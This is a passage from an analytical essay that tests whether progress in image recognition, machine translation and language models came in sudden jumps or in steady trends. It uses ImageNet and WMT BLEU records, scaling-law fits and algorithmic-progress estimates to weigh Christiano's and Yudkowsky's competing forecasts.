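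Those results gave good reason to expect that a large convolutional network would do well on ImageNet once somebody trained one, but much less reason to expect it in 2012 or to expect a lead of more than eight points over every rival. Traffic signs and handwritten characters have standard shapes and usually fill the picture, while an ImageNet photograph may show a half-hidden animal in long grass. It's also much easier to pick out the relevant contests now that we know which method won. Still, someone who followed convolutional networks as a separate subfield would have been less surprised than someone who followed only the ImageNet scores.

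### After 2012

To compare the later winners with AlexNet, we can measure each one against the average rate of progress from 2010 up to the contest before it. A negative number means the result was behind the trend.

| Year | Size in years, raw error | Size in years, logarithm of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 2013 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2014 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2015 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2017 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

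No later winner was a full year ahead of the trend. This is still true if the trend starts in 2012, which leaves out the slow early period. The 2014 and 2015 results are then 0.7 and 0.4 years ahead on the logarithmic scale.

But the later winners were closer to the trend mainly because the trend had become much steeper. AlexNet cut the winning error by 36% in a year, and over the next three years the error fell by an average of 40% a year. Both GoogLeNet and ResNet made larger proportional cuts than AlexNet did. On the logarithmic scale, 2012 therefore looks more like a kink, the first year of a faster pace, than an isolated jump. With only one result a year, nobody could have told a kink from a jump until at least 2013.

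Raw error showed both a jump and a kink. Before AlexNet, it fell by 2.4 points a year. It fell by 9.4 points in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and then by about 4.3 points a year until 2015. The kink hurt forecasts more than the jump did. Someone who extended the logarithmic trend of 2010 and 2011 would have predicted an error of about 18% in 2015, five times the actual figure.

Christiano's view also concerns how much of the total progress comes from jumps. The part of AlexNet's gain that exceeded the earlier trend accounted for 27% of the total fall in raw error between 2010 and 2017, or 14% of the fall in log error. By either measure, most of the progress came from outside this jump. These percentages understate AlexNet's importance, because later winners built on the same approach. If the older methods had stalled, much of the later progress would not have happened without the switch to that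 approach.

The field was growing. By 2014 the contest had attracted more than fifty institutions, and Christiano placed 2014 computer vision in the middle of his list and 2021 computer vision at the crowded end. The scores are consistent with his prediction that jumps become rarer as a field fills up. However, this is one subfield with one jump, and crowding isn't the only possible explanation. By 2015 the error was too low to fall by many more percentage points. The method had also changed only once, and almost any field would look smoother after such a change than in the year it happened.

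Koch and Peterson describe AI research after 2012 as a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger deep networks, in which reliance on benchmarks discourages people from exploring alternatives. If they are right, the growing number of researchers made surprises within deep learning less likely, but did less to reduce the chance of a surprise from a neglected approach. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes between working in a field and searching it for new ideas.

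Image classifiers also crossed the range of human performance in less than three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* counts AlexNet as the first entrant to beat its benchmark for a human beginner. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for a trained human annotator. Later that year, ResNet became the first contest winner with an error below the human figure, at 3.57%.

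The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The 5.1% came from one person's answers on 1,500 photographs, so its margin of error is about one percentage point either way, far larger than the gap between 5.1% and 4.94%. The person's mistakes included confusing similar categories (the dataset has 120 breeds of dog) and not realising that a category existed. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that beating this score doesn't mean machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

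### Better methods, more compute and more data

A steady fall in error could come from better methods or from running much the same methods on bigger computers. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how much each contributed, using the top-1 accuracy of more than a hundred vision models on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which a model's first guess is correct.

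In their statistical model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Effective compute combines the computing work that went into training with a bonus for better methods, and they fitted it as

**effective compute = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)**

The coefficients 0.159 and 0.154 are almost equal, so one year of better methods helped slightly more than multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. In repeated estimates on resampled data, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months on average, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Better methods had no clear effect on how much data a model needed.

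Dividing the credit for the improvement from one model to another is harder, because compute's share depends on whether one upgrades the methods or the compute first. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the split for all six possible orders of upgrading methods, compute and data, and averaged the results.

| Improvement | Better methods | More compute | More data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) to ResNet50 (2015) | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
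| AlexNet (2012) to ViT-e (2022) | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 (2015) to ViT-e (2022) | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

ResNet50 is a smaller relative of the 2015 winner, and ViT-e is a very large vision transformer, a newer type of network. Most of the early progress came from better methods, while most of the later progress came from more compute and data. This may have helped to keep later progress smooth, since a laboratory can buy a little more compute each year but can't plan when it will have a good idea. However, it can also buy a lot of compute at once.

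The finding that better methods supplied nearly two-thirds of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet50 is compatible with Koch and Peterson's view that deep learning took over without a major intellectual advance. The methods may have improved through many modest ideas after the takeover. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a test that supports this explanation. The researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to LeCun's 1989 network and cut its error by more than half without extra compute or data. He also found that a miniature vision transformer performed badly when limited to the 1989 network's compute. Some methods work well only with enough compute, which supports Yudkowsky's point about approaches that overtake their rivals late.

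The nine-month figure should not count as evidence that methods improved smoothly. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few results per year to do otherwise, and they warn that their data can't show whether the real rate was constant. Their model also can't measure how much of AlexNet's own gain came from better methods, because AlexNet is its starting point.

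The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 44-fold gain overall. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%. The second figure is so short because early methods would have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach 88%.

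*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a finding that differences in compute explain 71% of the variation in ImageNet performance between models. That figure probably overstates the contribution of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

### Image recognition in 2025 and 2026

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the best programs had become too accurate for top-5 error to distinguish them well. Top-1 error could still fall further, and by 2022 ViT-e's was 13.8 percentage points lower than ResNet50's. Top-1 scores are now nearly saturated too. *Introduction to Computer Vision* treats the contest as a benchmark that has essentially served its purpose.

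General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text now do much of the work that once required a specialised image classifier. Users can ask them about anything in a photograph, not just which of 1,000 fixed labels fits it. Developers test these models with questions about charts, documents and diagrams, and a sudden improvement at reading diagrams would barely change ImageNet scores. So no single measure covers image recognition from 2010 to the present. The annual contest scores also stop four years before 2021, the end of Christiano's list, where many of its entries fall.

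## Machine translation and the arrival of the transformer

Machine translation changed methods twice in the years after AlexNet. Neural networks replaced systems built on tables of phrases, and then transformers, a new kind of neural network, replaced the earlier ones. Nearly all large language models are now built on transformers. Yet in a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky about the future of translation, Christiano said that transformers "aren't that visible" on a graph of translation quality against time. His claim can be checked fairly directly against published scores.

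### The record from 2014 to 2018

Researchers usually scored translation programs with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a program's output shares with a human translation of the same text. Scores go from 0 to 100. BLEU's main weakness is that a good translation can score badly just because it uses different words from the human one.

The most convenient series of results is for English-to-German translation on the 2014 test set of WMT, an annual translation contest. The set contains 2,737 sentences from news stories. Many of the best results come from ensembles, which pool the predictions of several separately trained networks.

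| Date | System | BLEU, one system | BLEU, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Phrase-based contest winner | 20.7 | |
| 2015 | Early neural system | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| August 2015 | Neural system with improved attention | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| September 2016 | Google's neural system | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| January 2017 | Mixture of experts | 26.0 | |
| May 2017 | Convolutional network | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 | |
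| June 2018 | Transformer trained on more machines | 29.3 | |
| August 2018 | Transformer with back-translation | 35.0 | |

The scores up to 2015 come from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015). The scores for Google's system and the convolutional network come from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) and *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017). *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer and also lists the score for the mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each word.

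The scores are not perfectly comparable, because researchers used different scripts to calculate BLEU. According to *Cseq2seq* (2016), the phrase-based score of 20.7 was calculated with the contest's official method, but most of the neural scores were not. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), the output of the 2014 contest's best English-to-French system scored 35.8 with one script and 37.0 with another. The difference between scripts seems smaller for English to German, at 0.1 points for a neural system in *Cseq2seq* and 0.7 for the June 2018 transformer.

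### How far above the trend was the transformer?

From mid-2014 to May 2017, the best score rose from 20.7 to 26.4, or about 2 points a year. That trend predicts 26.6 for June 2017. The transformer scored 1.8 points more, a jump equal to 0.9 years of progress at that rate. The jump is smaller with other reasonable trend lines.

| Trend before the transformer | Points a year | Predicted for June 2017 | Size in years |
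| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score, mid-2014 to May 2017 | 2.0 | 26.6 | 0.9 |
| Best score, mid-2014 to September 2016 | 2.5 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| Best single network, August 2015 to January 2017 | 3.6 | 27.5 | 0.2 |

The jump in the middle row is so small because the record had hardly moved in the eight months before May 2017. Extending the 2014–2016 line would have predicted the transformer's score almost exactly.

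Even 28.4 may be too high. Vaswani et al. (2017), who invented the transformer, gave its score as 27.5 in the abstract for the conference proceedings, which would make the jump equal to about half a year of progress. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018), by another team, reported only 26.37 for a transformer trained on a single graphics processor, about the same as the best earlier ensembles.

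Progress didn't speed up over the following year either. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a score of 29.3, a gain of 0.9 points. So on this graph, Christiano was right. AlexNet's jump was about three times as large on the equivalent linear scale.

The step that stands out came in August 2018, when the score rose to 35.0. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) describes the transformer responsible, trained partly on ordinary German text that another program had translated into English. This supplied far more sentence pairs than human translators had produced for the contest. The trend from 2014 to June 2018 predicted 29.7, so the jump equalled about 2.5 years of progress at the earlier rate.

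It was probably smaller than that in practice. DeepL, a commercial system trained on high-quality translations, scored 33.3 on the same test, so existing systems were better than the published results suggested. The improvement in BLEU also depended on the language in which the test sentences were originally written. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) divides the 2018 contest's test set by original language. Facebook's back-translation system gained mostly on sentences originally in German, while many competitors beat it on sentences originally in English, which are what a user translating from English would have. Yet human raters scored back-translation systems higher than systems trained without back-translation, even where their BLEU scores were nearly the same.

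### A modest gain in quality and a large gain in compute

*Attention Is All You Need* also compares the computing work that went into training each system.

| System, English to German | BLEU | Training compute (billion billion operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google 2016, one network | 24.6 | 23 |
| Convolutional, one network | 25.2 | 9.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.0 | 20 |
| Google 2016, ensemble | 26.3 | 180 |
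| Convolutional, ensemble | 26.4 | 77 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 23 |

The small transformer beat every earlier system after twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors. It used about a sixth as much compute as the best earlier single network and a twenty-third as much as the best ensemble. These ratios understate the gain in efficiency, because the older systems would have needed even more compute to match the transformer's score of 27.3.

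We can roughly estimate how much more. The convolutional ensemble used eight times the compute of one convolutional network and scored 1.2 points higher, which is 0.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the ensemble would have needed about five more doublings to match the large transformer, bringing its compute to roughly 115 times the transformer's. The same calculation for Google's system gives about 100 times.

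I wouldn't rely much on these figures, because training many copies of a network is an inefficient use of compute. One larger network of the old kind might have done better with the same compute, which would make the equivalent gain smaller. The larger network might also have stopped improving before it reached 28.4, which would leave the equivalent gain undefined.

The results for French are less clear. The small transformer scored 38.1, below several older single networks. The large one scored 41.8 in the paper's table, using about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single network and a fiftieth of the best ensemble's. But the paper's text gives its score as 41.0, slightly below the ensemble's.

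Part of the saving came from how the transformer processes a sentence. Earlier neural systems mostly used recurrent networks, which process words one at a time because each step depends on the result of the one before. They often added attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on the most relevant words. The transformer relies on attention alone and connects every word directly to every other, so a graphics processor can process the whole sentence at once during training.

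A large gain in compute efficiency can look small on the BLEU graph because extra compute raised BLEU so little. At 0.4 points per doubling, a hundredfold gain is worth only 2.7 points, or a little over a year of progress at the earlier rate.

Christiano had discussed these training-compute figures with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He read them as a gain of about 100-fold for German and 10-fold for French, said this surprised him, and counted it as evidence against his view. He expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, and said he would be surprised to see another tenfold gain in translation. His later remark about the graph is correct, but it leaves out training compute, the measure on which the transformer fits his view least well.

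### Was the move to neural networks the larger break?

The first neural systems were worse than the phrase-based ones. An early version scored 16.5 on the German test, against 20.7 for the phrase-based winner. Better handling of rare words and an ensemble of eight networks raised the neural score to 21.6, and the neural record reached 26.3 by September 2016. The total gain over the phrase-based winner was 5.6 points, nearly three times the transformer's improvement on the previous best, but it took more than two years.

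Much of the progress came in small steps. Luong and colleagues started with a basic network that scored 11.3 BLEU and added one technique at a time until an ensemble reached 23.0. The largest single gain, 2.8 points, came from a form of attention. Christiano expects progress to look like this to people working in a field, although most of these techniques were useful only to those who had already switched from phrase tables to neural networks.

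The test set dates from 2014, so it can't show how fast phrase-based systems were improving before then. Without that earlier rate, we can't tell whether neural networks changed the rate of improvement.

Human evaluations suggest that the change was large. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička and Toral, 2017) reports that neural systems competed in nine language directions at WMT 2016 and were significantly better than phrase-based systems in eight. In the paper's own count of individual errors, the neural system made 54% fewer than the basic phrase-based one.

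Google asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 6. On English-to-French test sentences, the phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translators 4.82. The neural system closed about 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. On Google's own test sentences in six language directions, it closed between 58% and 87% of the gap. Google described this as reducing errors by about 60%, but the percentages come from average ratings, not counts of mistakes.

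People using Google Translate would have seen much of this progress at once, when Google replaced the phrase-based system for their language. Published results improved more gradually because they included neural systems that weren't yet good enough to release.

The same evaluation shows why small differences in BLEU are unreliable. Google further trained its French system to raise its BLEU score. The score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44. That 0.8-point gain in BLEU is almost as large as the transformer's gain in the year after its invention.

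Human ratings can also be unreliable. One test sentence described a woman whom "a dog walker" had spotted in a quarry. A rater gave the phrase-based translation full marks, although Google's researchers noted that it was ungrammatical and changed the meaning. The neural translation, which turned the dog walker into a dog sled, got 2 out of 6. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations from the 2020 contest, with the whole document in view. The translators' ranking of the systems differed substantially from that of the contest's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some newer automatic measures were more reliable than the crowd workers. Claims from 2016 that machines had nearly caught up with people therefore warrant some caution, but the difference between phrase-based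 and neural systems is probably large enough to be real.

### A method can be indispensable and hard to see

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's remark about the graph with an older example. In the 2000s, researchers found a way to train deeper networks by first building them from restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple two-layer networks. He said this advance probably hadn't been very visible on a graph either, but that nobody could reproduce modern results using only earlier methods. He thought it got many researchers thinking about what makes a deep network trainable, which led to better techniques.

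Christiano doubted that this method had mattered much historically. More broadly, he answered that a forecast shouldn't depend on whether we call a new network design fundamental or boring. He would predict how well translation will work from how well it works now and how fast it is improving.

These positions are compatible. A steady graph can depend on a series of new methods, each arriving as the previous one stops producing gains, and the near-standstill before the transformer may be an example. Extrapolating the trend works as long as new methods keep arriving. But the graph doesn't show what would have happened without the transformer, or what else people would use it for. BLEU scores don't measure its effect on language models, which became far larger than any translation system of 2017.

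### What they expected by 2024

Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median guess was that real-time text translation would be about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought speech translation would probably work too, with more delay and at higher cost, but that ordinary video calls wouldn't include it. He expected Google to have a reasonably large lead. He also expected the method to be dull. Developers would train a big language model, train it on existing translations, and finish with a smaller amount of high-quality data.

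Yudkowsky also thought much better translation was within reach, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, seemed to him to understand text well enough that its knowledge ought to support very good translation. He was less confident that anyone would soon work out how to use that knowledge, since he believed few people were doing basic research on translation. He thought it possible that one company would suddenly pull ahead. Christiano didn't expect an outsider to overtake Google Translate at its prices for widely spoken languages, though he thought a team of ten competent people could plausibly beat its quality.

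Both were broadly right about quality. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation between English and Italian with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence about everyday use, and it doesn't show how the system compares with Christiano's fast bilingual typist. Better translation did come from large language models, but both men had suggested it would, so this does little to decide between their views.

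Christiano's guess about Google's lead was less accurate. The organisers of WMT 2024 tested general language models alongside dedicated translation systems, and human raters placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for most of the eleven language pairs. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did similarly well on texts the organisers had chosen to be harder. These contests rank systems against each other on new texts each year, so their results can't extend the BLEU series or show whether quality jumped from one year to the next.

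Whether the 2024 result counts as a surprise from outside depends on which field you judge it against. Anthropic was new to translation, but it was one of the best-funded companies in language modelling, by then one of the most crowded parts of machine learning.

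## Language models: smooth loss and uneven abilities

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/20 has a loss of ln(20), or about 3.0, and a perplexity of 20.

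Developers train models to lower loss, so it passes the test of being something people were trying to improve. Users care whether a model can add, translate or write a program, and hardly any care about loss itself. Much of the argument over language models is about how those abilities relate to loss.

### How loss falls with compute

For a given design of network, loss falls with training compute along a curve called a power law, which Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020) made famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. One common form is

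**loss = E + A × C^(−α)**

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results, and a larger α means extra compute lowers the loss more.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set the floor E to 1.9 for a family of small modern transformers and found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. With 10^17 operations, the second term, which is the loss above the floor, is 2.26, and the predicted total loss is 4.16. With ten times as many operations, these fall to 1.83 and 3.73. Every further tenfold increase cuts the second term by another 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute.

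These curves can be very reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. This is the company's own account, but it fits what other researchers have found at smaller scales.

A power law relates loss to compute, so loss can fall suddenly from one year to the next if compute rises suddenly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which would lower the part of the loss above the floor by about 12% a year. If one laboratory instead used 100 times the compute of last year's best model, it would fit 3.3 years of compute growth into one year. The record would then be 2.3 years ahead of the trend, even though the new model's loss would be exactly what the power law predicts.

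### GPT-3 and the quarrel over loss

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old test made of newspaper text, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2. This means the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02.

During the 2021 debate, a forecaster on Christiano's side plotted the Penn Treebank record and concluded that GPT-3 was a jump, but not a very shocking one. Ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two, so the jump was small by the standard of three or four years for a young benchmark.

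Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, replied that this was precise but answered the wrong question. You can't tell from a particular loss that a model at that level will be useful while a slightly worse one is a toy. He asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted what GPT-2 could do at its size, or that a model about ten times larger would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody produced such a prediction. He also objected to treating the trend as an explanation, since the trend continues only if a new method arrives when the old one levels off.

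Christiano agreed that GPT-3 was important because it showed that the trends would continue when pessimists had expected them to stop. He thought people had extrapolated performance on specific tasks as well as loss, and that both supported this account. He offered to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or jobs, and invited Yudkowsky to suggest better measures. Yudkowsky answered that the important events are milestones, which are much easier to identify afterwards than to define in advance. He also expected most benchmark trends to continue from year to year, so he had little to gain from betting against them.

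Gwern's challenge is partly justified. The lack of predictions shows that the loss curve alone wasn't enough to make one, though it doesn't show that gradualists would have got it wrong. Gradualists also had a fair complaint, because it's suspicious if the abilities said to jump are always ones nobody can measure. Arithmetic can be measured, however. GPT-3 answered two-digit addition problems almost perfectly, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of them right.

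### Sudden abilities and harsh scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. This roughly fivefold difference would have made the date of the improvement hard to predict, even for someone who expected it.

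Wei and colleagues themselves warned that some scoring rules could hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this the centre of their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

If a ten-step task counts as correct only when every step is correct, and mistakes at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p^10.

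| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.85 | 19.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the success rate from about 11% to 60%. The table also shows why weak models can seem to have no ability. At 0.50, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a hundred-question test.

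Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in the GPT-3 family. When they scored arithmetic by how far the model's answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden improvement became gradual. With larger test sets, they found that the smaller models were already doing better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one requiring an exact match. By choosing harsh enough scoring rules, they made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly too.

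For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is still the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one bad line may not run. Gradual progress in the parts of a task can therefore mean a fairly abrupt change in what a model is good for.

How abrupt the rise is in years depends on how quickly accuracy on each step improves. Suppose it rises by 0.05 a year, from 0.80 to 0.95 over three years. Success on the whole task then goes from 10.7% to 19.7%, 34.9% and 59.9%. The average gain over the first two years was 12.1 points, so a straight line predicts 46.9% in the third. The actual result is about a year ahead of that trend. The scoring rule makes progress look faster, but it doesn't turn steady improvement into a large jump. But if a developer skips the two intermediate versions and releases the last one a year after the first, the public record shows a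 rise from 11% to 60% in one step. Both causes probably contributed a good deal to GPT-3's jump in arithmetic.

Later tests suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain threshold, even with scoring rules that gave credit for partial improvement. So loss did contain the relevant information, as Christiano's side had assumed, but researchers still had to find the threshold.

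In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to predict such thresholds. They gave small models extra training on the task in question, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and then extrapolated to models without that training. In some cases they could tell whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. At the growth rate above, that gives about one year's notice, but only for abilities that researchers already know to test for.

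### How uneven parts make a smooth whole

Loss averages over many kinds of predictions, from the end of a common phrase to the last line of a proof. Gwern guessed in 2021 that the smooth loss curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and colleagues, 2023) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model.

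"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, each of which it either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently needed units first. If the k-th unit is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after the network has learned n units, the part of the loss above the floor is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The loss can therefore follow a smooth power law even though the network learns each individual unit abruptly.

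For example, suppose α is 1, so that the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A network with the first 10 units lacks the required unit on 5.8% of occasions. With 20 units the figure is 3.0%, and with 100 it is 0.6%. The eleventh unit is needed on only about one occasion in 200, so adding it barely changes the total. But someone whose task depends on that unit will see the model go from useless to competent at that task.

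Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of many separate puzzles, some common and some rare. The network learned individual puzzles abruptly while its total loss followed a power law. In real language models, they found that some predictions improved abruptly with size and others improved gradually, perhaps because several units contribute to them. The evidence from real models is more tentative because the units are hard to identify. The work shows that total loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities improve suddenly, but it doesn't prove that language models work this way.

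In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen measured more directly how predictability differs between individual tasks and an average across tasks. He used results from eleven families of models covering five orders of magnitude of compute, and predicted each score from the results of models with about a tenth of the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. For individual BIG-bench tasks it was 18 points, though the predictions were still much better than chance.

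If errors of 18 points on 23 tasks were independent, they would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 4 points in the average. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that some of the surprises happen together, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A broad average reduces the effect of a surprise in one task much more than the effect of a surprise in all of them.

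Owen's results partly support both sides of the GPT-3 argument. A forecaster can predict roughly how good the next model will be overall and still be badly wrong about whether it can do a particular task. A tenfold increase in compute took only about 1.6 years, so these errors apply to fairly short forecasts.

### The estimate of a steady improvement in methods

The curves so far show the effect of giving more compute to much the same method, but methods also improved. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated this improvement using hundreds of published results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. Over the whole period, the improvement was equivalent to having about 22,000 times as much compute.

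This estimate sounds like the gradual progress that Christiano described, but like the earlier one for image recognition, it assumes a steady rate, so it can't show that progress was steady. One enormous improvement in 2017 would also have produced an average rate.

The average is uncertain. Anson Ho, the first author, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives the rate as threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold after an update to the data. He also accepts that a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill is potentially devastating. The model falsely assumed that all laboratories at a given date were equally good at training. Correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

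Another common assumption is that an improved method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly, because there was too little data to test an alternative. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training networks themselves.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

In their first set of experiments, they took a small modern transformer, replaced one later improvement at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

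They then included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into pieces. The combined factor was about 76, far below 22,000.

To find the rest, the second set of experiments trained LSTMs and transformers over a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. An older transformer without the later improvements had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089.

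The small difference in exponents matters because its effect grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss 2.5 above it. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. At 2017 compute levels, the advantage is about 77-fold, similar to the roughly 100-fold gain Christiano saw in the German translation results.

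The other change whose value depended on scale was a correction to how training compute is divided between model size and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of the extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly 3.2 times as much of each for the same increase in compute. The difference matters little at the scales Kaplan's team tested, and more at larger ones.

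Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Equivalent gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

They conclude that progress in methods was less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Taken at face value, this counts against the claim that most progress comes from many small steps.

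It also explains how a few changes could look like steady progress. If researchers invented nothing after the modern mixture-of-experts transformer and only trained it with more compute each year, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two curves keeps widening. Compared with an ordinary transformer, Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at a constant twofold. A single invention from 2017 can therefore look like a decade of steady improvement in the statistics.

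When Christiano considered this kind of change in September 2021, he at first declined to count the move from LSTMs to transformers as a major jump because he thought the measured effect was too small. He added that he would be surprised by an idea that made the difference between a method that didn't scale and one that did. Gwern replied that LSTMs looked poor beyond about 100 million parameters and that nobody could have built a GPT-3 from them. The new experiments support a milder version of Gwern's point. The LSTM's curve doesn't flatten in the range tested, but it is less steep, and the disadvantage of staying with LSTMs grows without limit.

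There are several reasons why the 72% in the table overstates the case against Christiano.

These experiments compare the transformer with a plain LSTM and skip the designs in between. Translation systems had already added attention to LSTMs, and Christiano described the transformer as roughly an LSTM with attention, minus the LSTM. Some of the 352-fold gain is therefore due to earlier work, but we can't tell from these experiments how much.

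Compute also contributed more to the fall in loss than methods did, and developers could increase their spending on it gradually. Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period that Ho and colleagues studied, while the gain from methods in the table is about three and a half. The switch to the transformer accounts for two and a half of the combined ten and a half orders of magnitude, or 24%.

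Even a 77-fold gain arriving all at once in 2017 would have equaled only about three years of growth in compute, which is a notable jump for a young field but much smaller than 77-fold sounds.

### What the 2026 replies add

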